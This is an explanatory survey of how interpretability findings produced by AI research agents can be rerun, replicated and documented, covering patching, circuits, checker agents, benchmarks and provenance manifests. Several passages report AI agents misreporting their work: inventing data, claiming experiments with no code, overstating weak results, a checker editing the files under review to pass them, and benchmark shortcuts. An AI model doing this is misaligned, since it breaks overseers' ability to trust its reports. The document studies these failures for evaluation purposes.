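# Provenance and rerunning of interpretability experiments done by AI agents

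## What does it mean to rerun an AI agent's interpretability experiment?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network's internal values produce its outputs. A researcher runs a trained model on some text, looks at its internal values, alters a few of them and records how the output changes. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) describe the aim as reverse engineering the algorithm that a model's weights carry out, in terms a person can follow.

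AI agents, which are language models with tools for running code, now do a good part of interpretability work. An agent picks the experiments, runs them and writes a claim about the network. A finding is that claim together with the experiments offered to support it, and its provenance is the record of where each input, setting and number came from. Whether someone else can rerun a finding depends on its provenance and on what "rerun" means, since checkers use the word for at least three different things.

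### Activations, circuits and dictionaries

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every layer it computes a list of numbers for each token, called activations. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, this list is a running total that starts from the token's identity and position, and each layer adds to it. GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019 and interpretability researchers still use as a standard test case, has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. An attention head gives a weight to the current token and every earlier one, and copies information from the heavily weighted tokens into the current token's total. If x is the total that enters an attention layer, the layer adds h₀(x) + h₁(x) + … + h₁₁(x), one term per head. Because the terms are added, an experimenter can remove or replace one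 head's output without changing the others in that layer.

Activation patching is the usual way to test what one such component contributes. The experimenter runs the model on a clean prompt, then on a counterfactual prompt that differs in some chosen detail, and then on the clean prompt again, overwriting one activation with its value from the counterfactual run. The effect on a token t is the change in the model's probability for it: Δ(t) = p_patched(t) − p_clean(t). If t is the right answer, a negative Δ means the component was helping and a positive Δ means it was hindering. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) warn their agent in its instructions that a Δ of zero is ambiguous, because the component may have no influence on the answer or may hold the same information on both prompts. The size of Δ depends on the choice of counterfactual,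 so the counterfactual prompt is as much a part of the result as the clean one.

A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that carries out one behaviour. To test a proposed circuit, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of each attention head outside it with that head's average output over a set of reference prompts, then measured whether the model could still do the task. Their circuit for choosing the correct one of two names has 26 attention heads.

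Another difficulty is that a single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that addresses this by learning to rewrite an activation h as a sum of a few directions from a large set, h ≈ b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …, where b is a constant, each d is a fixed direction, and nearly all the strengths z are zero for any given token. The set of directions is called the dictionary, and each direction is a feature. *SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) uses dictionaries with 131,072 features per layer from Gemma Scope, a public collection for Google's Gemma 2 models. In its layer-9 dictionary, feature 41424 responds to Portuguese text, and adding a multiple of its direction to the model's activations makes the model answer English questions in Portuguese. The number 41424 identifies this feature only within that dictionary, and training again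 from another seed (the number that fixes a program's random choices) yields a different dictionary.

### An agent studies one attention head

The natural next word after "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" is "Mary". Wang and colleagues tested GPT-2 small on 100,000 sentences of this type. It scored the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time and gave the right name an average probability of 49%. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of only 79.7% for the same model on the same kind of sentence, when the model has to produce the name as its next token. The 99.3% and 79.7% figures measure different things, so anyone rerunning either experiment needs to know which measure it used.

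Haklay and colleagues gave this task to an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. A person supplies 20 prompts and a list of the heads in the known circuit, and the agent studies the heads one at a time with four tools. The first lists a prompt's tokens with their positions, and the second shows a head's attention weights. The third, the logit lens, passes an internal value through GPT-2 small's final layer to show which next tokens score highest. The fourth does activation patching. The agent writes the tool calls, and a separate program runs them on GPT-2 small and returns the results as text.

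In the published trace for head 9.9 (layer 9, head 9, counting from zero), the agent starts from results that the program computed in advance. At the final "to", the head puts a weight of 0.81 on "Joseph" when Gregory is the giver and 0.87 on "Ryan" when Kenneth is. The logit lens often gives the attended name a probability above 0.9. From this the agent drafts five hypotheses about what the head picks out: the recipient of a gift, the other person whatever the verb, whoever the sentence names first, a word at a certain position, or some mixture of these. It then writes new prompts to tell the hypotheses apart: sentences in which someone talks or listens instead of giving, sentences with the names in the other order, and sentences with three people. It also requests a patch that replaces the head's activation with one from a prompt where the head attends to somebody else. The agent uses the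 results to revise its hypotheses, and the loop repeats. On average, it repeats 4.5 times and uses 14.2 tool calls per component.

The trace ends with the agent's written conclusion that head 9.9 identifies the human recipient of an action. As evidence, the agent lists an attention weight of 0.7 to 0.95 on the person who is not acting, and a drop of 0.08 to 0.16 in the probability of the right name when it removes the head's contribution. It adds that the head is inactive for companies and planets, and that it carries structural information rather than the identity of a particular name.

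That last point fits poorly with the older work. Wang and colleagues class head 9.9 as one of three "name movers", which copy whichever name they attend to. When they passed 1,000 name tokens through these heads' output matrices, the same name was among the top five predictions more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The agent's finding therefore combines measurements, an interpretation of them, and a general claim about human social situations that goes well beyond both, and a rerun bears on each of them differently.

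### The subject model and the research agent

That experiment involved two neural networks. GPT-2 small was the subject model, the one under study. Claude Opus 4.1 was the research agent, which planned the experiments and wrote the report. The subject model's weights are public, so anyone can keep a copy that will give the same activations years later, apart from rounding. The research agent runs only on servers that Anthropic or its partners control, and companies withdraw such models on a schedule. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the company told developers on June 5, 2026 that it would retire Claude Opus 4.1, and requests to retired models fail.

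AI models are retired quickly by the standards of published research. Kim, Wilf and colleagues (2025), in *From Reproduction to Replication*, tested how well agents could fill in missing functions in research code and then run the experiments. Claude 3.7 Sonnet performed best with one function missing, and Anthropic retired it on February 19, 2026. In *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, Anthropic explains that it retires old models because of the cost and complexity of keeping them publicly available, and it lists "limitations on research" among the downsides. It has also promised to preserve the weights, so Anthropic could still replay an experiment later, but the promise gives outsiders no access.

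Losing the subject model does more damage than losing the research agent. Without the agent, Claude Opus 4.1, a checker can still load GPT-2 small and run every patch in the trace. If the subject model is lost, which can happen when it is also a hosted product, the patches can't be run at all. Some experiments also depend on a third model. Tan and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o to grade how strongly each feature steered the text, so reproducing their steering scores exactly requires GPT-4o as well as Gemma.

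### Three kinds of repetition

**Re-execution** means running the stored code on the same inputs, subject model and dictionary to see whether the same numbers come out. For head 9.9, a checker would feed in the agent's own prompts, repeat the patches and look for the fall of 0.08 to 0.16. This does not require a research agent. If the numbers match, they came from this code and these inputs, not from invention or a typing error, and the files are complete. If they do not match, the cause may be a missing file, a newer software library, the wrong saved version of the model, a random choice without a recorded seed, or a number that the code never produced. Until someone finds the cause, the finding lacks support, but the mismatch is not evidence that the head does something else.

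A rerun that matches the original also repeats every mistake in the code. One call in the published trace reads the attention pattern at position 10 in three prompts at once. Counting words and full stops, "Sarah and Michael went to the park. Sarah talked to" is one longer than the other two, so position 10 cannot be the last word in all three unless the tokenizer splits a name. Rerunning the call would return the same slightly misplaced measurement every time. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes a more serious case from outside interpretability. A reviewer inside an automated research loop reran all five first drafts and got the reported numbers each time. One regenerated paper matched the original byte for byte, but that draft had the only critical fault in the series. Control runs with shuffled data or other seeds produced changes as large as the real data did,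 and the agent presented the effect in the abstract anyway, without applying a rule it had set itself beforehand.

**Replication** means testing the same claim with newly written code, new data or a newly trained dictionary. To check the claim about head 9.9, someone might write a separate patching script with different names and sentence templates, or run the copying test that Wang and colleagues used. Success shows that the claim does not depend on one script or one batch of prompts. If the replication fails, the claim may be wrong or too broad, or the new version may differ from the original in a detail that matters. More data can sometimes help decide which. For example, an earlier paper had labelled head 2.6 of another small model, Pythia-160M, a "previous-token head", which attends to the token just before the current one. When their agent did not find this consistently, Haklay and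 colleagues ran the head on 150 ordinary texts. The previous token received the highest weight in 42% of cases, which makes the old label look too simple.

The third option is a **fresh investigation**, in which the research agent gets the same question and starts from nothing. It may choose other prompts, run other tests and reach a different claim. *Infinity Machine* (2026) describes an agent system for research problems whose answers a program can verify. Each result comes with the solution, the verifying program and file hashes, so anyone can re-check it without the agents, but rerunning a session produces different proposals. The variation between runs depends on the agent. Tan and colleagues ran each of their agents three times on 20 feature-finding tasks and scored the results out of roughly 100. Claude Opus 5 averaged 65.41 with a standard deviation of 0.41 between runs, and GPT-5.6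 Luna averaged 50.27 with a standard deviation of 7.40.

When fresh investigations agree, the agent reaches that conclusion reliably from that question. Their agreement is evidence about the subject model only to the extent that the agent relied on its experiments. Haklay and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.1 to describe the name-choosing circuit without running anything, and it listed the heads and their roles from memory, including head 9.9 as a name mover. They then mixed scrambled values into the tool results. The agent's accuracy fell sharply once the scrambled share passed about 70%, so it was using the evidence, but they could not tell whether it was filling gaps from memory below that level. When investigations disagree, either the agent is inconsistent or the question allows several answers, and a checker has to re-execute or replicate both findings to learn whether either one holds.

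Published work uses "reproduction" and "replication" inconsistently. Kim and colleagues define reproduction as running existing code and replication as writing the code again from the paper. *RECLAIM* (2026) uses "reproduce" for an agent running the smallest experiment that could support a paper's central claim. *The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) checks "reproducibility" partly by running the code and partly through an independent "replication run" done without looking at the original report. Haklay and colleagues use "replication" for an agent arriving at explanations that human experts have already published. The interpretability company Goodfire, describing its own working habits in *You and Your Research Agent*, counts several agents reaching the same conclusion on the same question as a replication. Readers therefore learn little from a claim that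 a finding "reproduced" or "replicated" unless they know which parts of the original work the checker reused and which the checker redid.

### What agents can do, and who checks them

By late 2026 agents could handle many of the separate steps of interpretability work, with uneven skill. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 84 small transformers whose circuits are known by construction. The best agents picked the right type of role for 79% of components and described the whole task correctly in 83% of cases. Most failures came after the agents had formed a hypothesis, when they wrote incomplete test plans or code that crashed. In the feature-finding test of Tan and colleagues, the best agent, Kimi K3, scored 65.82 overall, against 85.56 for features chosen by human experts. Agents came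 close to the experts at finding features that respond to the right texts (92.91 against 98.92) but fell well short at finding features that steer the model (31.47 against 57.75). Agents also misread their own measurements. Claude Opus 5, looking for a Portuguese feature, submitted one that responded more strongly to its own English control sentence (4.50) than to the Portuguese original (3.81). A rerun would reproduce both numbers, because the error was in how the agent read them. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that current specialised tools, such as activation oracles (models that answer questions about another model's activations), give interpretability agents no clear gains. Most of the field's successes, with or without agents, come from narrow tasks with fixed inputs (*Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, 2026), which are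 the easiest kind to rerun.

Rerunning experiments matters in practice because agents produce findings faster than people can review them. At Goodfire, every researcher and engineer uses AI tools daily, and the company calls human verification the main bottleneck. Its staff have seen agents generate synthetic data when a bug blocked the real experiment, describe a weak score as a meaningful signal, and accept a suspicious 100% accuracy as a breakthrough. Chenhao Tan, in the talk *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, said that in 2025 the hard part was reviewing and trusting experiments rather than running them. Human experts working with Bai, Tan and colleagues needed 2.2 hours on average to evaluate a single research output. A complete log does not remove the burden, because someone has to read it. In *Formally Verified Autoresearch for Analyzing the Expressivity of Multi-Head Attention*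 (2026), the platform kept every prompt, message and tool call, but working out which approaches had advanced, failed or lapsed still took substantial review.

Interpretability is better suited than most sciences to automating some of this work. Tan calls it a "dream problem" for research agents because an experiment needs only a model and some computing power, and an intervention on the model can test the claim directly. In principle, anyone with the same files can repeat every experiment. Bai and colleagues tried this on 30 research outputs, 20 from agents and 10 from people, and found at least one reproducibility failure in more than 90% of them.

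## How many of these experiments rerun today, and can a second AI system check them?

The figure of more than 90% comes from 30 research outputs and a strict way of counting. Bai and colleagues published it in February 2026 together with MechEvalAgent, an AI system that runs an interpretability project's code and marks the project against a checklist. The figure covers much more than findings whose results fail to reproduce on a second run.

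### Thirty projects and a checklist

Ten of the 30 outputs are replications by an agent. Bai and colleagues gave a research agent the goal and hypothesis of a published paper, such as finding the parts of GPT-2 small that complete three-letter acronyms, and the agent planned and ran the experiments itself. Ten more came from agents working on open questions, such as how a model represents sarcasm or why it struggles to write an exact number of words. The last ten are repositories that human researchers released with their papers.

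The checker received all 30 in the same format: a plan, the code and data, a walkthrough of the code, and a report. The research agent wrote these parts as instructed. Repositories written by people rarely contain a plan file, so Bai and colleagues took the goal, claims and method of each from its published paper.

MechEvalAgent runs on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and keeps its work in Jupyter notebooks, which store each block of code next to its output. Separate agents fill in different parts of a 23-item yes-or-no checklist.

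| Part of the checklist | What has to hold |
|---|---|
| Consistency (5 items) | Conclusions match the recorded results; the code carries out every step of the plan; effects are clearly more than negligible; the report justifies its choices; key results come with error bars, intervals or tests |
| Instruction following (4 items) | The plan keeps to the goal and method in the human's prompt; tests confirm the role claimed for each circuit component |
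| Execution quality (4 items) | Each block of code runs without error, computes what the text describes, does not repeat another block, and serves the goal |
| Replication quality (7 items) | The plan and walkthrough suffice to reconstruct the experiment; the software environment installs; results hold over several runs; any demo works; new numbers fall within 5% of the old; new conclusions agree with the old; the new write-up adds nothing unsupported |
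| Generalisability (3 items) | The finding holds for at least one example on another model and one on new data; any new method works on a similar task |

The execution and replication items together make up "reproducibility". For the replication items, a new session of the same model receives the plan and the code and tries to reproduce the results. It does not receive the report, so it cannot copy the reported numbers. Another agent then compares the two sets of results.

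Bai and colleagues ran the evaluation three times on each project and counted an item as passed only if it passed in all three runs. One human judge also reran each project's code and marked the project on the same checklist. Because each project had only one human judge, the study doesn't measure how often two experts would disagree about the same project. The three judges were all co-authors, so each had a stake in the tool.

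### What "at least one failure" counts

A project counts toward the 90% if even one reproducibility item fails in any of the three runs, and some of those items have little to do with whether the results can be reproduced. The clearest example is the item on repeated code. Agents often paste the same block several times to run it on different inputs, where a programmer would write one function. MechEvalAgent marked this as a failure and the human judges mostly did not, so they agreed on that item only 30 to 40% of the time. A crash can also count against a project even if the agent fixed it a few blocks later, which Bai and colleagues say agents often do. The execution items failed 60% of the time on average and account for most of the 90%.

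The counting rule pushes the figure up further. Each project has thirty chances to fail, from ten reproducibility items checked in three runs, excluding the demo item, which applies only to some projects. Suppose the checker wrongly failed a sound item 5% of the time. If all thirty verdicts were independent, a flawless project would still get at least one failure with probability 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 79%. If the three runs always agreed, the probability would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The actual runs were closer to the second case, since on most items all three agreed for more than 90% of projects. The 5% rate is only illustrative, but it suggests how much of such a figure can come from the checker's errors.

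Some failures bear directly on rerunning. Bai and colleagues report a high failure rate on the item that requires new numbers to be within 5% of the old ones. They trace the execution failures to missing packages, model loading, and mismatched array shapes when code reaches into a transformer's internals. Anyone rerunning these projects would hit the same obstacles, whether a human or an agent wrote the code. The human repositories passed 78.9% of all items, the agents' replications 75.0%, and the agents' open-ended projects 75.7%, so by this list the agents did only slightly worse than published researchers. The one large gap was on the item for error bars and significance tests, which 60% of the human repositories passed and none of the 20 agent projects did.

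### How good was the checker?

The judges recorded 87 failures, and MechEvalAgent caught 67 of them. It also reported 51 that the judges had not recorded, many of them in reproducibility, where a person has to spend time running things. Its verdicts matched the human ones more than 80% of the time across the checklist. Agreement rose to 89.4% when Bai and colleagues replaced the all-three-runs rule with a majority vote.

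Bai and colleagues also tested two weakened versions of the checker. One could read only the final report, and the other could read the whole repository but not run anything. Agreement with the judges fell to about 45% on average, which the researchers take as evidence that a checker has to run the code.

These agreement percentages can mislead because the human judges passed most items. With around 20 applicable items per project, the 30 projects produce roughly 600 human verdicts. If each of the 87 failures is one failed item, the judges passed about 85% of items, and a checker that passed every item would have agreed with them about 85% of the time. The weakened versions failed items when they could see no evidence, so their drop from above 80% to 45% partly reflects that stricter default as well as a real loss of information. The share of failures MechEvalAgent caught, 67 of 87, is a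 better guide to what it can do, and it means the tool missed nearly a quarter of what one expert noticed.

The 51 extra issues are harder to weigh because no outsider determined which were real. The judges gave MechEvalAgent's verdicts and reasons from one run average ratings above 4.7 out of 5, so they mostly accepted its points after reading its arguments. The study's appendix also reports averages of 1.57, 2.83 and 0.17 agent-only issues per project in the three areas. That makes about 137 over 30 projects, so this count and the 51 can't be in the same unit.

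A judge needed 2.2 hours on average, with averages of 1.0 hours for an agent's replication, 2.3 for an open question and 3.35 for a human repository. MechEvalAgent usually took less than 30 minutes for an agent's project and about an hour for a human one, but the three-run rule roughly triples those times.

### What went wrong in particular projects

The acronym project is the best example of a result that a rerun did not reproduce. The research agent reported a correlation of 0.66 as its measure of how well its circuit accounts for GPT-2 small's outputs. MechEvalAgent got 0.72 in all three of its runs. The results differed because one line in the research agent's code stopped a loop after the first 20 examples. The report did not mention this limit, and MechEvalAgent followed the written instructions and used the full dataset. The human judge had found nothing wrong with this item.

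Rerunning the stored code would not have revealed this discrepancy, since the code returns 0.66 every time. It appeared only because the checker wrote its own version from the description. The discrepancy is a mild problem for the claim, because the circuit did better on the full data than the agent had reported. The provenance was inadequate, though, because a reader could not have known which examples the number was based on.

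In a project on how models represent uncertainty, the human judge criticised the research agent for moving to GPT-2 Medium without giving a reason. MechEvalAgent found a branch in the code that loads GPT-2 Medium only if the first choice of model fails to load. Bai and colleagues credit MechEvalAgent for this, because the switch did have a reason. But if someone reran the project on a computer where the first model loads properly, the same script would study a different network and produce different numbers without an error message.

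The human repositories had more ordinary faults. One, for a paper on removing a concept from a language model, lacks the code for two tests the paper reports: probes that check whether the knowledge is still there internally, and attacks that try to bring it back. A checker can rerun the main method but not these tests of whether it works. Another, for a paper on how models track what characters in a story believe, includes a notebook that won't open because a closing brace is missing. The brace takes a minute to fix, but both repositories get the same "fail" on the checklist.

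A rerun would not reveal other problems, which are in what the agent wrote about its numbers. In the name-choosing task, the agent's proposed circuit kept −4.2% of the model's performance in the agent's own test, but the report said the evidence "strongly supports" the hypothesis. In a project on unanswerable questions, disabling the supposedly important circuit did 0.73 times as much damage as disabling random components. Human judges were sometimes better than MechEvalAgent at spotting such problems. One noticed that a neuron's support value of +0.13, reported as an average over a whole multilingual task, came from the translation part alone, but MechEvalAgent missed this.

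Sometimes a reported experiment has no code to rerun. The blog post *MechEvalAgent* (Bai, Holtzman and Tan, 2025), which describes an earlier version of the tool, reports that some agents claimed to have removed components and measured the effect when their code contained no such experiment. Running the files alone would not reveal this, so a checker has to start from the report's claims and look for the code behind each.

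### When the checker changes the evidence

MechEvalAgent is itself a language model with permission to run code. In early runs it sometimes edited the source files of the project under review to justify a pass, although its prompt forbade edits. To check code quality, it was instructed to copy the code exactly and run it, but it sometimes ran only selected functions or altered the copied code without reporting the change. Bai and colleagues also report that where the checklist left room for interpretation, the checker tended to award a pass.

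For rerunning, a checker that silently repairs the code is worse than one that misses an error, because it reports that the code works when the published files still don't.

Bai and colleagues responded by restricting which files the checker could write to and putting the project under version control, so that any change to the originals would show up. They also tightened the prompts, which by their account nearly solved the problem, and had a separate agent compare the old and new results. The rule that one failing run outweighs two passing ones helps too, because it limits the effect of a lenient run. These measures mainly protect the original files. The altered copies were in the checker's own workspace, where it needs write access, and catching them requires comparing each copy with the original line by line.

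### What a match with a published answer proves

Ten of MechEvalAgent's projects repeat published work, which a language model may have read in training. Hiding the report from the checker does not remove what the checker already knows. Haklay and colleagues studied this problem in March 2026, using the agent that examined head 9.9. They tested whether the agent would reach the same explanations as six circuit analyses by human experts. Three of the six tasks (names, acronyms and greater-than) are also replication tasks in the MechEvalAgent study.

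| Task | Subject model | Components in the circuit | Groups named by the experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the right name | GPT-2 small | 18 heads | 6 |
| Choosing the right name | Pythia-160M | 14 heads | 7 |
| Greater-than ("The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17") | GPT-2 small | 8 heads, 4 feed-forward layers | 2 |
| Completing acronyms | GPT-2 small | 8 heads | 3 |
| Naming the colour of an object | GPT-2 Medium | 27 heads | 3 |
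| Tracking which object is in which box | LLaMA-7B | 64 heads | 4 |

(Even here the provenance slips. The caption on the paper's list of heads for the colour task gives the model as GPT-2 XL. The head numbers never go above 15, which fits the 16 heads per layer of GPT-2 Medium.)

The agent wrote a description of each component, and Claude Opus 4.1 then grouped the components by shared function. OpenAI's GPT-5, acting as judge, matched each description to one of the experts' explanations. Haklay and colleagues analysed each component three times and repeated the grouping five times per analysis. The agent scored fairly well but usually fell short of a perfect match. High scores are easier to reach on some tasks than on others because the judge picks from a short list, which has only two expert explanations for the greater-than circuit.

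For comparison, they built a much simpler system that gave Claude a fixed batch of measurements for each component and had it write a description in one go, with no chance to form a hypothesis or design a test. This system did about as well as the agent. A match with the published explanation is therefore weak evidence that the agent's experiments were good, since a system that chose no experiments could match it too.

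Memory is one possible reason. As the earlier section described, Claude listed the heads of the name-choosing circuit without running anything. GPT-5, the judge, could also recall much of the circuit. Haklay and colleagues point out that Claude's recall was hard to notice, because Claude never said during its analysis that it recognised the task, most of its explanations avoided the original paper's vocabulary, and its answers were imperfect even though it knew the published ones. To a reviewer, the transcripts would have looked like reasoning from data.

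Informed guessing is even harder to rule out. Claude said every time that it did not recognise the box-tracking task and could not name the heads, yet it still sketched a mechanism broadly like the published one. In its sketch, the model binds each object to its box, stores the link, looks up the box in the question and fetches the object. There are only so many sensible ways to do this task, so a competent guesser will often come close to the published account. Few circuits have detailed published explanations, and most tests of this kind use the same handful.

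A failed match is also ambiguous, because the published answer may be wrong. The experts had labelled 40 heads in LLaMA-7B as "value fetchers", which find the right object and copy it to the end of the sentence. Haklay and colleagues tested all 40 on 500 examples. Some fit the label well. Head 15.5, for example, put its highest attention on the correct object 90% of the time. Head 24.5 did so 17% of the time, and in 66% of cases the word its output favoured most was one of the wrong objects. An agent scored against the published answer would still lose marks for not calling head 24.5 a value fetcher.

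They also propose a test that needs no answer key. An attention head has one set of weights that decides which tokens it attends to (KQ) and another that decides what it copies from them (OV). If two heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should hardly change the model's predictions. The distance between heads h₁ and h₂ is

d(h₁, h₂) = ½ (√JSD_KQ + √JSD_OV),

where JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how far the model's next-token probabilities move after each exchange. A good grouping puts heads with small distances together. The silhouette score expresses this as a number between −1 and 1. On the name-choosing task in GPT-2 small, random groups scored −0.28, the experts' groups 0.21, and the agent's groups 0.03 on average and 0.12 at best.

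Remembering a paper can raise an agent's score only by leading it to better groups, and anyone with the model's weights can recompute the score. But the score covers only attention heads, and it tests whether the heads in a group behave alike, so a group can score well even if its description is wrong. The experts' own groups for the colour task scored only 0.02. Haklay and colleagues call the score a proof of concept, which seems right.

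### When the agent sets its own targets

An AI system has less opportunity to rely on memory when it has to rebuild an experiment from the text of a paper, at least if it must show the computation behind every number. Hans and Bilionis (2026), in *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers*, tried this outside interpretability, with four papers on machine learning for physical systems. Two use neural networks trained to satisfy differential equations, one recovers equations from data, and one estimates physical fields and their uncertainty. The agent, OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.4, received each paper's source text and any public data but was not allowed to use the original code, so this is replication in the terms used here.

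The agent first lists the claims it will reproduce, called targets, and how it will judge success for each. It then works through them one at a time. A target counts as matched only when a checking program outside the agent finds a recorded run, a link from the output to the code, settings and seed, a comparison with the paper, and a place in the final report. The program also compares file hashes so that the agent can't pass off the paper's own figures as new results.

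Hans and Bilionis ran the procedure three times per paper. All twelve runs finished, and all 158 targets matched. But the agent chose both the targets and the pass marks, which makes this result less impressive. For one paper, it listed 8 targets in two runs and 25 in the third. The kind of pass mark also changed between runs, so the same claim needed a numerical match in one run and only a similar overall pattern in another. For one of the neural-network papers, all three runs used the same kind of pass mark on only 5 of 11 claims.

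As a separate test, Hans and Bilionis set their own thresholds, based on the accuracy reported in the original papers, and fixed them before comparing the runs. Of 39 numerical results, 37 fell within the thresholds. The other two had errors of 4.8% against a threshold of 1%, and 16.4% against a threshold of 10%. The agent had recorded both as matched.

I think 37 of 39 is the most important number in this study, and a good result for an agent working without the original code. However, the agent could see the published results throughout, and it replaced 25 of its recorded runs with corrected ones before accepting its final evidence. Many of these corrections were probably sound, since papers leave out seeds, sampled data and optimiser settings, and an agent has to try things. But a process that keeps adjusting until the output agrees with the paper will tend to end in agreement. The saved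 record of the replaced runs shows how much adjusting took place. The study covered only four papers and one agent, and it did not test how the same agent would do without the procedure.

### Where benchmarks for rerunning code stand

Most of the difficulty so far has been in judging results. On the more basic matter of getting someone else's code to run, agents have improved very quickly. The standard test is CORE-Bench, which gives an agent the code and data of a published paper and has it install everything, run the analysis and answer questions about the output. In the hardest version the agent gets no installation recipe. The figures in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) for this version include 35.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 26.7% for GPT-5, both using CORE-Agent, the scaffold that came with the benchmark. (A scaffold is the program around a language model that supplies its tools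 and manages its work.)

By June 2026 the best agents solved nearly every task in the test. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 solved all 39 tasks of a corrected edition and that several other agents reached 97.4%. Scores stayed high on 19 further tasks, mostly from engineering and physics, and two agents solved all of them. Better models account for only part of the rise. At the same effort setting, GPT-5 scored 26.7% on the old edition and 84.6% on the corrected one, where it also ran in a different scaffold, Codex. GPT-5.4 solved 94.9% of the tasks in Codex and 51.3% in CORE-Agent, so a claim that "GPT-5.4 can rerun this paper" is incomplete without the name of the scaffold.

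Once agents could finish most tasks, Nadgir and colleagues read the logs and found 15 tasks with errors, such as wrong reference answers, and 20 that allowed a shortcut. The shortcut was usually a file left over from the original run that contained the answer, so an agent could score without running anything. An agent checking interpretability work could take the same shortcut if the project folder includes old outputs. In another case, the links to the data were broken, and GPT-5.4 in CORE-Agent searched the web for the paper's published result and submitted a number from the wrong experimental condition.

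Even honest reruns usually involve changes to the code. In one task, several agents hit a crash because a file path was too long for the operating system, and they fixed it harmlessly by changing one data-loading setting. In another, an agent could not install a required package, so it wrote a small substitute that defined only the piece it needed, and it got the right answer. Agents that found the cause of a problem and fixed it succeeded 95.2% of the time, compared with 67.8% for those that gave up on the original code and wrote their own. When a rewrite doesn't match the paper's number, it is unclear whether the paper or the rewrite is wrong, so a checker should report whether it repaired the original code or wrote its own.

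The near-perfect scores also depend on how CORE-Bench chose its papers. Its makers drew every task from packaged projects they had already confirmed could be rerun. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) criticises this selection and notes that in some fields more than half of published computational results fail to reproduce even with the original data and code. REPRO-Bench deliberately includes social science papers that reproduce badly and has the agent grade each paper from 1 to 4. The 2026 paper reports that agents still do poorly on it. Because CORE-Bench includes only projects that can be rerun, it does not test whether an agent can recognise a result that can't be reproduced. MechEvalAgent's record on that in interpretability is the 67 of 87.

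Agents still seem able to reproduce results from messier papers when a person is available to help. Nadgir and colleagues had five team members reproduce one result from each of 20 machine learning and social science papers, without first confirming that all of them could be reproduced. Working without AI took 2.11 times as long as working with GPT-5.4. Five of the 25 attempts without AI reached the three-hour limit, but none of the 25 with GPT-5.4 did. In 19 of the attempts with GPT-5.4, the agent needed no help after a person had started it. The team had no independent reference answers, so the study measures time saved but not whether the reproductions were correct.

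Agents judge their own reruns poorly. Nadgir and colleagues had five agents repeat the CORE-Bench tasks five times and state their confidence after each attempt. The agents were right 93% of the time, but their average confidence was 32.1%. Their confidence fell as commands failed along the way, though these failures were unrelated to whether the final answer was right. No agent's ratings separated its correct answers from its wrong ones better than chance, so a reviewer can't rely on them to pick out the doubtful reruns.

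## Which files and settings have to come with a finding?

Several of the failed reruns above trace back to a detail that was missing from the project's files or hidden in them. Interpretability findings depend on more such details than most computational results do, because the experimenter reads and changes values inside a network. Two programs can get identical predictions from a model and still compute different internal values.

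A manifest is a file that lists every input and setting behind a finding, each with an identifier exact enough for someone else to fetch the same thing. Many of the identifiers are hashes, which are short strings that a program computes from a file's contents. Changing one byte of a file changes its hash, so two people whose copies have the same hash have the same file.

### The model and the software around it

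The same model name can refer to different weights. Most developers of open models publish them on Hugging Face, where they can replace the weights, settings or tokenizer without changing the name. A script that requests a model by name alone gets the newest version on the main branch. To get a particular version, the programmer has to pass a revision, which can be a branch, a tag or a commit hash (the identifier of one saved state of the model's repository). The owner can move a branch or a tag, so only a commit hash always refers to the same version. Pythia, a family of models built for research on training, has 154 checkpoints per model, each on its own branch, so "Pythia-160M" can refer to any of 154 sets of weights.

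Without the revision, a checker can load and run a different version of the model and get different numbers for no visible reason. The manifest also needs a hash of the weights file, because people load models from mirrors, local folders and compressed copies, and because an owner can delete a repository. A checker can use the hash to confirm that a copy from elsewhere is the right one. The script should compute the hash when it runs, so that the manifest records the model the script actually loaded. This would have exposed the silent switch to GPT-2 Medium in the project on uncertainty.

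The tokenizer usually sits in the same repository, but its settings don't. Many models are designed for text that begins with a special marker. TransformerLens, a library that many interpretability researchers use to read and patch activations, adds such a marker to every prompt by default, even for GPT-2, whose own tokenizer does not. The marker moves every other token one position along and takes the first position, where transformers often compute unusually large activations that can set off features for no meaningful reason. "U" with a space before it is also a different token from "U" without one. The simplest protection is to store the token numbers that went into the model, so that a checker can skip the tokenizer.

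A different library version can crash a script or silently change the experiment. Through version 4, Hugging Face's Transformers library loaded models in 32-bit precision by default. Version 5 defaults to the precision the developer saved the model in, which is often 16-bit. The same script can therefore run at a different precision after an upgrade.

A worse case affects code that accesses a model's layers directly, as people often do with NNsight, a library for reading and changing values inside ordinary PyTorch models. In older releases of Transformers, a layer typically returned a tuple whose first item held the activations for all prompts. In newer releases, many layers return the activations themselves, so code that takes the first item gets the activations for only the first prompt, and the rest of the script may still run on them.

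Some libraries also rewrite a model's weights when loading it. TransformerLens's long-standing loading function does this by default to make circuits easier to analyse. The model's predicted probabilities stay the same apart from rounding, but its activations change. GPT-2 normalises each activation before a layer uses it, partly by subtracting the mean of its numbers. Since the mean has no effect on the layers, TransformerLens removes it in advance. For example, an activation with only three numbers, (5, 3, 1), has a mean of 3, so it becomes (2, 0, −2), which has the same effect on the next layer. Now suppose a dictionary feature's strength is the first number minus 3, or zero if that is negative. Its strength is 2 on the original activation and zero on the rewritten one. If the agent switched rewriting off and a checker loads the model with the default settings, the checker could find that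 the feature never fires.

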